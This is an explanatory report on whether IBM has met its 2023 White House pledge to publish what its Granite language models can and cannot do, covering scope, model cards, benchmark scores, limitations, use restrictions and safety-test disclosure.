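# IBM's White House pledge to report what its AI models can and cannot do

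## What IBM promised and which models the promise covers

In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on the safety testing, security and public documentation of their models. Seven companies signed in July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On September 12 the White House announced eight more companies: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which grades all sixteen signatories.

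In the sixth commitment, the reporting pledge, IBM promised to publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, what people should and should not use them for, and how they performed in safety tests. To judge whether IBM kept this pledge, we first need to know what it promised and which models the promise covers, and the second is surprisingly hard to determine.

IBM sells mainly to businesses, and its main generative models are a family of language models called Granite. Recent Granite models have open weights, which means IBM publishes the trained numbers, or parameters, that make up each model. Anyone can run or alter these models under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence. Model size is usually measured in parameters, and "8B" means eight billion of them.

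Developers tend to document their models in model cards and technical reports. A model card is a short public document that comes with a model and describes its uses, test results and limits. A technical report is longer and covers how the developer built and tested the model. Both usually give scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks for comparing models. Some also cover red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. In the part of the pledge on publishing results, the term for this is "adversarial testing".

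### Seven things to report

IBM signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The sixth item has a one-sentence heading and a short paragraph of detail, which together give seven things to check. Wang and colleagues split the item the same way when grading.

| What to check | What the signatories undertook to publish |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the model or system can do |
| Limitations | Weaknesses in performance serious enough to affect where its use is appropriate |
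| Appropriate uses | The domains that suit the model |
| Inappropriate uses | The domains that do not |
| Safety evaluations | The evaluations the company ran, including those for dangerous capabilities where publication is responsible |
| Societal risks | A discussion of the model's effects on matters such as fairness and bias |
| Adversarial testing | The results of the tests that helped the company judge whether the model was fit to deploy |

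Some of these items require more than others. For societal risks, the companies promised a "discussion", so a few honest paragraphs would probably be enough. For adversarial testing, they promised results, so IBM would fall short if it stated that it had red-teamed a model but left out what the testers found.

The item on safety evaluations covers only those a company has "conducted", so a company that ran none would have none to publish. The first of the eight commitments partly closes this gap. In it, the signatories promised internal and external red-teaming of all major public releases in scope, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication and bias. They also promised to describe their red-teaming and safety procedures in the same public reports, so a complete report would cover how the company tested as well as what it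 found.

The pledge does not prescribe a format, so IBM could use a model card, a technical report or a web page, as long as it includes the promised content.

The signatories also promised nothing about training data, computing power, energy use or model design, which people often group under "transparency". When IBM announced Granite 4.1, it disclosed that the language models had trained on approximately 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and described the stages of that training. This is useful to know, but the pledge did not require it, so it does not affect whether IBM kept the pledge.

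### Which models are in scope

Between July and September, the White House changed the clause that defines which models the commitments cover. In the July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples of that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2.

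That wording would have left out Granite, which IBM does not present as a rival to the strongest models. IBM calls the Granite 4.1 language models small, compares them with open models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and markets its vision model as a cheaper alternative to frontier models for reading documents. If IBM had signed the July text, it could probably have kept its promise without publishing anything about Granite.

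The September text covers a company's model if it is "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" that the same company has produced. Under this definition, the pledge could cover IBM's releases for the first time.

The White House loosened other parts of the text in the same revision. The September version adds that companies' responsibilities depend on their role, and that risk management is specific to each system's capabilities. It also qualifies the list of red-teaming topics with "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". So the text IBM accepted covers more of its models but leaves more room to argue about what it requires for each one. The wording of the reporting pledge stayed the same.

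Granite 4.1, from April 2026, shows how difficult the scope clause is to apply. The language models come in sizes of 3B, 8B and 30B. According to IBM, the 8B model "consistently matches or outperforms" the earlier Granite 4.0 32B model, which has four times as many parameters. (The older model is a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, so the gap in size overstates the gap in computation.)

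It is unclear whether this makes the 8B model "more powerful", since matching an older model is not the same as exceeding it. The clause also includes the word "overall", while IBM's announcement focuses on following instructions and calling external software tools, two skills that matter to business customers. A small model could beat a larger one at both and still know less about the world. However, IBM advertised the new models as a "performance breakthrough", which would weaken any later argument that the 8B model was no more powerful than its predecessor.

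It is easier to decide whether the promise covers the 30B model. IBM reports that the 4.1 models significantly outperform Granite 4.0 models of similar size, and the natural comparison for the 30B is the older 32B. If the 32B was IBM's most advanced model at the time, the promise covers the 30B by IBM's own account. IBM does not claim that the 3B model outperforms a model as large as the 32B.

The promise's scope also depends on the word "current", which could refer to the day IBM signed or to the day of each new release. If the baseline is IBM's best model of September 2023, nearly every Granite language model of 2026 probably exceeds it, perhaps even the smallest. If the baseline is updated with each release, the promise covers only models that beat everything IBM has already released, and the 8B might be excluded simply because the 30B was released with it. An updated baseline would also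 let a company release any number of second-tier models without reporting on them, which seems hard to reconcile with the stated aim that users should understand the systems they use.

The clause applies less clearly to the other models in the Granite 4.1 collection. The embedding models turn text into numbers for search and generate nothing. The speech and vision models generate text, but they are specialized, and it would be hard to argue that a transcription model is more powerful "overall" than a general language model.

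The pledge doesn't say how powerful a model must be to count, set a threshold of size or computation, or appoint anyone outside IBM to decide which models are covered. The most defensible reading seems to be that it covers the largest Granite 4.1 language model under either meaning of "current", while the smaller ones are arguable. Since IBM released the language models as one family, a report on the whole family would largely resolve the question.

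### Loose wording and no referee

IBM has some latitude over which releases of in-scope models to report on, because the companies promised reports for "significant" public releases and did not define the word. A new generation of Granite surely qualifies, but a minor update might not.

The exception for dangerous capabilities is more troublesome. Companies have to publish evaluations of these capabilities only to the extent that doing so is "responsible". This is reasonable in part, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could itself be dangerous. But companies do not have to disclose that they have withheld something. If a Granite document contains no results on biological risk, a reader cannot tell whether IBM ran the tests and withheld the results, judged the tests irrelevant to a small model built for business use, or never ran them.

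The commitments are not legally binding, as Axios noted in *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge*, and companies face no penalty for breaking them. Wang and colleagues fault the White House for not setting up a way to monitor what the companies did or inform the public about it. They recommend that future commitments include a follow-up, such as a report from each company after six months on what it did to fulfill each promise.

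This problem affects the reporting pledge, the sixth commitment, less than the other seven. A company could guard its unreleased model weights well without telling anyone, and outsiders could not confirm it. Wang and colleagues accept that their grading may miss such private compliance, but they single out the sixth commitment as the exception because the companies promised publication itself. If IBM tested a model for safety and did not publish the results, it may have kept the first commitment, but it did not keep the sixth, unless the results were too dangerous to publish. Missing evidence therefore counts against IBM here in a way that it would not for the other commitments.

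### Whether the pledge still stands

The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023 and might have led to such regulations, but the Trump administration rescinded it. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments were separate from the order and remained in effect after its repeal.

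The EU's AI Act is the best candidate for a regulation on the same issues. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, took effect on August 2, 2025. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply, and Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that IBM was among the first 26 signatories. The European Commission still lists IBM as a signatory in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

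The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and the transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Given how IBM positions Granite, that chapter probably has little relevance to it. So for IBM, the European rules overlap with the parts of the pledge about describing a model and much less with the parts about safety tests.

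Unlike the White House commitments, the code has someone to check compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement for companies that sign the code on whether they follow it. The duties in the Act bind IBM whether or not it signs the code.

It seems fairer to treat IBM's pledge as still in force despite European law. The White House text does not specify whose regulations would release IBM from the pledge. But IBM made it to the US government, as part of an effort to build an American legal regime, and European law overlaps with the pledge only partly at best.

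IBM did not sign the newer White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so that agreement does not change IBM's pledge. President Trump and six companies signed the accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which were in the July 2023 group, attended the event but did not sign (Stan, *‘This is a start’*, 2026). Of the seven companies that signed alongside IBM in September 2023, only Nvidia signed the accord.

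The accord covers internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In early December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, though Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, so the accord would be a poor substitute for a promise to report to the public, even for a company that signed.

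### What IBM already favoured before signing

IBM appears to have said little publicly about the pledge in September 2023. Axios quoted the White House chief of staff and Adobe's general counsel, but nobody from IBM. The company said more about the executive order that followed. In *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, chief executive Arvind Krishna praised the order's focus on government purchasing and argued that open innovation was the best way to address concerns about AI safety.

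IBM had stated its views on documentation four months before it signed, when its chief privacy and trust officer testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, urged Congress to pursue "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI and the strictest rules for the riskiest, such as decisions on credit or employment. She said companies should have to carry out impact assessments for those uses, including tests for bias.

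Montgomery also wanted the law to require developers to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs, and what data they trained it on. IBM's request to Congress on training data went further than the voluntary commitments the White House later asked companies to make.

Montgomery told the senators that IBM used AI FactSheets, which she compared to nutrition labels, to help clients and partners understand how its models work and perform.

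This makes it hard to credit the pledge for what IBM has published since. IBM already wrote factsheets and lobbied for mandatory disclosure, so it might well have described Granite's capabilities and limits anyway. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem for every signatory, and want companies to make clear what they changed because of a commitment. IBM's pledge clearly went beyond the factsheets in that it is a promise to the public, while Montgomery described the factsheets as a service to clients and partners. Montgomery did not mention adversarial testing, so published red-teaming results would be better evidence that the pledge changed something than another description of what Granite does well.

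## Checking Granite's documents for capabilities, limitations and permitted uses

IBM covers the first four items of the reporting pledge unevenly. It reports capabilities in detail but limitations only briefly. It names tasks that suit the models but hardly any domains. Most of its warnings about inappropriate uses are outside the model cards, where someone who downloads a model could easily miss them.

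The newest models to check are the Granite 4.2 language models, which IBM released on August 25, 2026 in the same three sizes as Granite 4.1. IBM's model cards *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026) and *granite-4.1-8b* are especially useful because each gives scores for all three sizes. Only two benchmarks appear under the same name on both cards, and the new 30B model, which the pledge almost certainly covers, beats the old one on each. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions, the new model scored 77.60 and the old one 64.09.

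### Which releases came with a card and a report

In 2023 IBM published a paper on its first Granite models, which had 13 billion parameters, and in 2024 it published another on Granite 3.0. Since then it seems to have relied on model cards and blog posts to document its main language models.

| Release | Model card | Longer document |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 (2024) | Yes | Paper |
| Granite 3.2 (February 26, 2025) | Yes, added six days earlier | Technical article, same day |
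| Granite 3.3 (April 16, 2025) | Yes | Announcement; no paper apparent |
| Granite 4.0 (October 2025) | Yes | Repository page and extended test results; no paper apparent |
| Granite 4.1 (April 29, 2026) | Yes | Technical blog post |
| Granite 4.2 (August 25, 2026) | Yes | Technical blog post |

The cards generally come out with the models, because most people download Granite from the website Hugging Face, where the card is the front page of each download. The IBM staff member ranarag submitted the card for Granite 3.2 on February 20, 2025, in *Adding model card for 8B model*. The page had a row of zeros in place of a paper's identifying number. Six days later, IBM (2025) announced the launch and referred readers to a technical article for the test results.

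In mid-2025, after three more releases, IBM was still pointing to the Granite 3.0 paper when asked about training data. Its answer appears in the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which asked IBM a long list of disclosure questions.

Granite 4.0 does not appear to have a paper either. IBM asks researchers who use the models to cite *granite-4.0-language-models*, the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, and would probably ask them to cite a paper if there were one.

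IBM's blog post on the next generation, *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, is close to a technical report. It describes five phases of initial training and four stages of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers), and gives test results for the models before and after they learned to follow instructions. A blog post counts under the pledge, but it makes the information harder to find and check. For *Data Story*, its survey of the Granite 4.2 documents, the data-labelling company Kili Technology had to piece together the training process from several IBM pages, and found four different figures for the amount of synthetic code.

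### Capabilities

IBM's reporting on capabilities is good. The Granite 4.2 card has 20 rows of results, covering programming, tool use, reasoning, instruction following and long documents. A selection appears below. IBM gives no score for the 3B model on the two tests that require a model to work through software tasks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 3B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult academic questions | 67.84 | 74.04 | 77.60 |
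| MMLU-ProX lite | Similar questions in many languages | 27.78 | 61.06 | 66.64 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 54.80 | 64.14 | 66.41 |
| AIME25 | A 2025 high-school maths competition | 78.33 | 86.67 | 89.17 |
| SWE Bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software | – | 47.67 | 57.00 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a computer's command line | – | 20.56 | 29.24 |
| BFCL v4 | Calling external software tools | 52.41 | 52.39 | 61.39 |
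| RULER 128K | Using information in very long texts | 55.30 | 71.41 | 81.38 |

Because Granite's weights are open, anyone who doubts these scores can rerun the tests. They can download the model, give it the benchmark's questions under the same settings, and grade the answers by the benchmark's rules. IBM publishes its recommended settings, including the "temperature", which controls how random each answer is. It also names the Nvidia software on which it based its testing framework.

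The card leaves out some details needed for a careful replication. The AIME has 30 problems, so a score of 89.17 means 26.75 correct answers, which is possible only as an average over several runs, and IBM doesn't say how many. The card also doesn't describe the software that let the model edit files and run commands in the programming tests, and this software can make a large difference to the score. As of September 9, 2026, Kili Technology had found no independent reproduction of the main Granite 4.2 results.

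IBM's pages also report different scores for the same model. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Granite 4.1 8B scored 85.37 according to its card and 87.20 according to IBM's blog post. Both pages give 80.21 as the model's average on a group of four coding tests. The blog post's scores on those tests average to almost exactly that, but the card's average to 81.59, so IBM may have updated the individual scores on one page and forgotten the average. The differences are too small to change anyone's view of the model, but someone who reran the test would not know which score to try to match.

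### Overlap between training data and test questions

A benchmark score is much less informative if the model's training data included the test questions, because the model may have memorized the answers. The score would then overstate how well the model handles new problems. Test questions can get into training data by accident, since people post them online and developers train on huge amounts of web text. The AIME25 problems, for example, had been public for over a year when IBM released Granite 4.2.

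Developers can measure the problem by searching the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test questions. They can then report the overlap for each benchmark so readers know which scores to trust less.

In 2025 IBM told the Stanford researchers that it had not measured overlap for the Granite 3 models. According to Stanford CRFM, IBM said it would publish a technical report on Granite 4 "later this summer" and would calculate overlap with a method similar to the one used for Tulu 3, an openly documented family of models.

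IBM does not appear to have published that report. The Granite 4.1 and 4.2 cards and the 4.1 blog post contain no overlap figures. In the blog post, IBM mentions "leakage detection" as one step in filtering its data but doesn't explain what kind of leakage it looked for. Kili Technology also found no description of how IBM kept benchmark questions out of the training data for Granite 4.2.

The Granite 4.1 scores include one hint that overlap could matter. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems, and GSM Symbolic rewrites them with different names and numbers. The 30B model scored 94.16 on the original and 75.70 on the rewritten version, while the 3B model fell only from 86.88 to 81.32. Memorization could explain the 30B model's larger drop, since larger models tend to memorize more. But so could a simpler fault, such as the grading software failing to recognize the format of the 30B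 model's answers. Overlap figures would help show which explanation is right.

The pledge doesn't mention overlap, so IBM didn't break it by leaving these figures out. But IBM apparently didn't do something else it had said it would do, so its capability scores deserve somewhat less trust.

### Limitations

IBM pledged to report weaknesses serious enough to affect where people should use a model. Both 8B cards have very similar passages headed "Ethical Considerations and Limitations".

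| Statement | Granite 4.1 8B | Granite 4.2 8B | Specific to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM fine-tuned it mostly on English, so other languages may be weaker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A few worked examples in the prompt can help with those languages | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| It may give inaccurate, biased or unsafe answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Users should test and tune it for their own task | Yes | No | No |
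| Its visible reasoning may contain unpolished thoughts | No | Yes | True of most reasoning models |
| Users should pair it with Granite Guardian, IBM's model for detecting harmful text | Yes | Yes | No |

The text changed only slightly for Granite 4.2. IBM added a sentence about the model writing out its reasoning before it answers, and dropped the sentence urging users to do their own safety testing. The limitations passage in *granite-4.2-30b*, the 30B model's card as reposted by the Hugging Face user bboyk, opens with the same words as the 8B card's, so IBM seems to have written one passage for the whole generation.

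The new passage contains nothing about acting as an agent, which is the main thing IBM built Granite 4.2 to do. An agent can run the wrong command or call the wrong tool, and a company deciding whether to give one access to its systems would want to know how often that happens and in what circumstances.

IBM's score tables are a better guide to the models' weaknesses than its limitations passages. In the limitations passage of the 4.2 card, for example, IBM writes only that performance in other languages "may vary compared to English". But the 3B model scored 67.84 on MMLU-Pro and 27.78 on the multilingual version, a gap of 40 points, while the gap for the 30B model was 11 points. The two tests may differ in more than language, but a company that needed a small model for Japanese or Arabic would probably want to avoid the 3B, and it couldn't learn that from the limitations passage.

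Factual knowledge is another example. In the 4.1 card, IBM reports scores on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions that models find hard to answer from memory. The 8B model scored 4.82 out of 100 and the 30B model 6.81. IBM lists "Question-answering" as a capability in the same card but does not mention this weakness in the limitations passage. Low scores are normal for small models, and a business can work around this by having the model look up answers in documents. IBM left SimpleQA out of the 4.2 card, so readers can't see whether the newer models do better.

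It is also unclear how much text the models can handle at once. The 4.2 8B card advertises a limit of 512K tokens, but IBM's documentation, *Granite 4.2*, describes an extension to that length for the 30B model only. The longest test on the card uses 128K tokens, and the 8B model scores 71.41 on it, down from 80.99 at 64K.

IBM has therefore published a fair amount about what its models do badly, mostly as numbers that readers have to interpret. That seems enough for partial credit on limitations. IBM would earn most of the rest by adding a short paragraph in plain language, based on scores it already has.

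### Appropriate uses

In the 4.1 card, IBM describes the intended use as following general instructions and serving as a basis for AI assistants "across diverse domains, including business applications". It lists nine capabilities, such as summarizing, classifying and extracting text, answering questions and completing code. The shorter list in the 4.2 card, labeled "Best For", consists of reasoning, code generation, tool calling, agentic workflows and multilingual dialogue.

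These lists would help a developer choose a model, but they name tasks, whereas IBM pledged to report domains. A developer learns that Granite can summarize a document, but not whether it is suitable for summarizing medical records or legal contracts.

The lists also barely distinguish the models. The 8B and 30B cards have the same "Best For" list, although the 8B model completed only about a fifth of the tasks on Terminal-Bench. IBM is a little more specific in its documentation, recommending the 3B model for devices with limited computing power, the 8B for general business applications and the 30B for complex reasoning.

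### Inappropriate uses and the licence

Neither 8B card lists any inappropriate uses. IBM's restrictions appear mainly in the terms for watsonx, its cloud service for AI, which customers can use to run Granite on IBM's computers. According to the text that IBM gave to Stanford CRFM, watsonx customers agree not to use the models:

- for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of human rights
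- to distribute false, misleading, disparaging or obscene content
- to make fully automated decisions in critical processes, or where life, property or someone's legal rights are at risk
- to impersonate others deceptively or hide the fact that a user is dealing with AI
- to create or spread malware

The terms add that IBM did not intend the service for "high-risk" uses as the EU's AI Act defines them, and that customers who want to use it that way should contact IBM's privacy office.

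None of this applies to someone who downloads the weights. The Apache 2.0 licence lists no forbidden uses, and people may sell the software if they keep the required notices. IBM confirmed to the Stanford researchers that it does not restrict the behavior of the downloadable models, and treats this as a selling point. In the 4.2 card, IBM writes that the licence allows "unrestricted commercial and academic use".

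Suppose a bank wants Granite to reject loan applications without human review. Doing this on watsonx would probably break the bank's contract with IBM. If the bank downloads the same model from Hugging Face instead, it doesn't agree to any such rule, and the model card doesn't warn against this use. Lending law still applies in both cases.

IBM does advise people who download the models. It told the Stanford researchers that its Responsible Use Guide covers recommended and discouraged uses. The guide is probably IBM's best evidence that it has met this part of the pledge, because companies pledged only to report inappropriate uses, not to forbid any. The 4.1 card links to the documentation site that hosts the guide but does not mention the guide itself. In the 4.2 card, IBM's safety advice is to use Granite Guardian.

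IBM's product page, *Granite*, also states that users may not generate output that infringes copyright. The rule appears below the marketing material, next to IBM's promise to protect customers against intellectual property claims. Neither the two 8B cards nor the Apache licence includes it, so it is doubtful whether it binds someone who never visited the page.

IBM deserves some credit for its public watsonx terms, but they cover every foundation model customers use through the service, including other companies' models. They set out what IBM doesn't want customers to do with AI in general, and contain little about Granite's particular weaknesses.

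### Two easy mistakes

IBM Research's launch post, *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, discusses capabilities at length but has no section on limitations, so treating it as a report on limitations would give IBM too much credit. In the post, IBM claims that software agents built on the models can "operate seamlessly in terminal environments", but the largest model scored 29.24 out of 100 on Terminal-Bench.

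Even IBM's technical pages sometimes overstate Granite's performance. A chart caption in the 4.1 blog post describes the 30B model as "leading across all benchmarks", which may be true of the benchmarks in the chart, but in the full table on the same page, the 8B model beats it by 11 points on a multilingual maths test. The product page also gives the 3B model a score of 66.34 on τ³-bench, a test of tool use in conversation, while the 4.2 card gives 45.78 and labels that figure an average.

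Certification can mislead in a similar way. When IBM launched Granite 4.0, it advertised that Granite had been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. Passing such an audit is worthwhile, but the audit covers IBM's processes and does not identify where a model fails.

The other mistake is to use one version's documents to describe another. This is easy to do with IBM's answers in Stanford CRFM's report, because they don't all describe the same model. IBM gave training costs for Granite 3, running speed for Granite 3.1 and hardware for both Granite 3.0 and 4.0, and it listed capability scores without naming the model tested.

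IBM built Granite 4.2 on the 4.1 base models, so the 4.1 blog post also describes the first part of 4.2's training. But 4.1's test results can't be assumed to apply to 4.2, because the further training could have raised or lowered the scores. The 4.1 card includes safety scores, while the 4.2 card has none.

In the 4.2 card, IBM directs readers to GitHub for a full list of training datasets. When Kili Technology looked on September 9, two weeks after the release, the folder for those disclosures held only a notice that IBM was still preparing the files.

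## Whether IBM reports its safety tests and their results

IBM has reported less about safety as its Granite models have improved. For Granite 3.0, in 2024, it published results on five safety benchmarks, two of which measure bias, and discussed societal risks. For Granite 4.1, it published three safety scores per model and nothing on bias, and the Granite 4.2 model card has no safety scores. IBM has described its red-teaming several times but has published almost none of what the testers found.

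### How AttaQ works

IBM's main safety test is AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions that its researchers published in 2023. Each question asks for something a model should refuse to provide. The tester passes the model's answers to a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate each answer. The tester then averages these ratings in each of seven categories, and a higher score means safer answers.

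In 2025 IBM gave Stanford CRFM these scores for Granite 3.0 8B:

| Category | AttaQ score |
|---|---|
| Deception | 0.87 |
| Harmful information | 0.86 |
| Violence | 0.86 |
| Explicit content | 0.85 |
| Discrimination | 0.85 |
| Substance abuse | 0.84 |
| Leaking personal information | 0.81 |

The seven scores add up to 5.94, so the average is about 0.85. This is probably best read as an average grade. It doesn't mean the model handled 85% of the questions safely, because the reward model rates answers on a scale instead of passing or failing them.

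In its Granite 3.0 paper, IBM reported that its models beat similar-sized models from Meta and Google in all seven categories. The questions are public, so outsiders can check this.

But IBM also uses safety benchmarks to decide what to train on. According to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the safety team runs Granite through the latest benchmarks, looks for gaps, and generates training examples to fill them. The team works from about 80 written policies on how the model should handle sensitive topics. Training to fill these gaps seems like a sensible way to make a model safer, but it makes a high benchmark score weaker evidence that the model would resist an attack IBM hadn't thought of.

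### The release threshold

IBM told Stanford CRFM that a Granite model must average at least 0.8 on AttaQ, and that it would hold back a model that scored lower until it was safer. Granite 3.0 8B passed by about 0.05. This is some of IBM's most useful safety reporting, because the pledge asks for the results of adversarial tests that helped a company judge whether a model was fit to deploy, and IBM disclosed the test, the pass mark and the score.

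An average lets high scores in some categories make up for a low score in another. A model needs a total of 5.60 across the seven categories to pass, and Granite 3.0 8B scored 5.94. Its score for leaking personal information could have dropped from 0.81 to 0.47, with the others unchanged, and it would still have passed. IBM could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each category.

The threshold also leaves out risks that AttaQ doesn't measure. None of its seven categories is specifically about biological weapons or hacking, and a set of questions can't show what a model would do as an agent with access to a company's systems.

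IBM's answers to Stanford include another AttaQ score, 8.15, in a list of capability scores. This doesn't fit the scale of 0 to 1 that IBM used for the seven categories. IBM's Granite 4.1 model card gives AttaQ scores out of 100, and the 8B model scored 81.19. On that scale, 8.15 would be far below the release threshold.

So 8.15 is probably a typing error. IBM also seems to have taken the list of scores from a model later than Granite 3.0 8B, without naming it. The list gives a score of 80.89 on the maths test GSM8K, but IBM's paper gives Granite 3.0 8B only 68.99.

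### Red-teaming and outside testers

According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, IBM puts the Granite language models through "single-shot and adaptive multi-turn red teaming" with ARES, an open-source tool from IBM Research. A single-shot attack is one message. In an adaptive multi-turn attack, the attacker changes tactics over a conversation in response to the model's answers, which is closer to how a determined person would behave. IBM doesn't say on that page how many attacks it tried or how many succeeded.

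IBM told Stanford CRFM that it also pays two outside companies to red-team some Granite models before release. Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco, provides an automated tool. HiddenLayer did manual red-teaming, but IBM mentions this only for Granite's vision model. IBM named no outside company that had red-teamed the main language models by hand.

IBM said it has no control over the results, but both companies send them to IBM. The public therefore depends on IBM to publish them, and it does not appear to have done so. IBM Research mentions outside partners and third-party red-teaming tools, and claims that Granite models "can withstand adversarial attacks", but gives no success rates or examples of failures.

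IBM has a reasonable excuse for withholding some details. Once people have downloaded an open model, IBM can't fix their copies, so publishing a successful attack could do lasting harm. But IBM could publish the share of attacks that succeeded in each category without explaining how to carry them out. It pledged to report results, but it has mostly just named its testers and tools.

### No measure of what safety training achieved

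IBM has not published a comparison of Granite's safety before and after safety training. Such a comparison would help readers judge how much of a score of 0.85 comes from the training.

IBM told Stanford CRFM that it doesn't measure a model's risks before supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which the model learns from example answers to follow instructions. IBM addresses safety during that stage. Before then, a model mainly continues whatever text it receives, and IBM considers it unsuitable for benchmarks designed for finished models.

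This is a fair objection to testing the untrained model, but IBM could instead fine-tune two copies, one with the safety examples and one without, and run AttaQ on both. That would require an extra training run, though a small model would probably need little computing power. IBM may already have some of the data, since it improved Granite 3.0's safety training in rounds, checking the model's behavior and adding examples where needed.

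The pledge doesn't require this comparison, but it would be especially useful for an open model like Granite, because users can retrain the model and may weaken its safety training.

### Bias and societal risks

IBM's reporting on societal risks was at its best in the Granite 3.0 paper. Besides AttaQ, IBM ran four benchmarks and compared the 8B model with two competitors:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Better score | Granite 3.0 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
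|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | Fairness across gender, race, religion, politics and profession | Lower | 46.14 | 46.43 | 55.46 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotypes | Lower | 63.44 | 64.04 | 62.31 |
| ALERT | Safe answers to 14,763 prompts | Higher | 98.89 | 99.05 | 96.48 |
| SALAD-Bench | Safe answers to 21,318 questions | Higher | 95.30 | 90.51 | 74.41 |

CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. A model with no preference would score about 50, so Granite's 63.44 shows a clear bias, though the bias is about the same in all three models. IBM deserves credit for publishing an unfavorable result.

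The paper also has a short section on social harms, which covers misinformation, hate speech, privacy leaks and malicious use. Most of it would apply to any language model, but IBM acknowledges that benchmarks reveal only some of these harms. IBM pledged only a "discussion" of societal risks, and the section and the bias scores together seem to meet that commitment. IBM had also covered social harms and ways to reduce them in *Granite Foundation Models*, its report on the first Granite models.

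IBM appears to have published no paper for Granite 4.0 or its successors, and for Granite 4.1 the bias scores are missing too. The 4.1 card has three safety results for each model:

| Granite 4.1 model | AttaQ | SALAD-Bench | Tulu 3 safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 81.88 | 93.95 | 66.84 |
| 8B | 81.19 | 95.80 | 75.57 |
| 30B | 85.76 | 96.41 | 78.19 |

If IBM still uses the 0.8 threshold, the 8B model passed by only about one point out of 100. It also scored lower than Granite 3.0 8B, although IBM may have changed how it runs the test. If the new model's scores are spread out like the old one's, its weakest category would score about 77, but readers can't check because IBM doesn't break down the AttaQ average by category on this card.

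The card doesn't discuss bias beyond warning that answers may be "inaccurate, biased, or unsafe". It has no separate results for CBRN risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) or for hacking. SALAD-Bench covers 66 categories of harm, so some of its questions may touch on these subjects, but the card gives only an overall score, which can't show how the model answered them.

The Granite 3.0 paper gives results from 15 cybersecurity tasks that IBM ran, but they don't show whether the model would help someone break into a system. The tasks included matching descriptions of attacks to standard catalogues and answering exam questions for security professionals. Granite's 8B model averaged 70.28, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.70. IBM presented the results as evidence that Granite is useful to businesses.

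### How Wang and colleagues graded IBM

The most direct outside assessment of IBM's pledge is a study by Wang and colleagues, who turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. They counted only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and judged each company mainly on its flagship model, which for IBM was Granite 3.0.

For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, the researchers searched the company's main documents and ran an automated web search for more. Two of them then scored every combination independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. When the two disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and settled on a final score.

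The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 combinations, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", but two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. After a rough correction for chance, the agreement is about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments. Disagreement at this rate is a reason not to read much into a one-indicator difference between companies.

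IBM met six of the seven indicators for the reporting pledge, or 86%, while the average company scored 64%. Amazon, Google and Nvidia also met six, and only Anthropic met all seven.

| Reporting indicator | Met? | IBM document behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Yes | Granite 3.0 paper |
| Limitations | Yes | Granite 3.0 model card |
| Appropriate uses | Yes | Granite 3.0 model card, which lists uses such as summarization |
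| Inappropriate uses | Yes | Terms for IBM's cloud service |
| Safety evaluations | No | Granite 3.0 paper, which has safety tests but no CBRN results |
| Societal risks | Yes | Granite 3.0 paper |
| Adversarial testing | Yes | Granite 3.0 paper |

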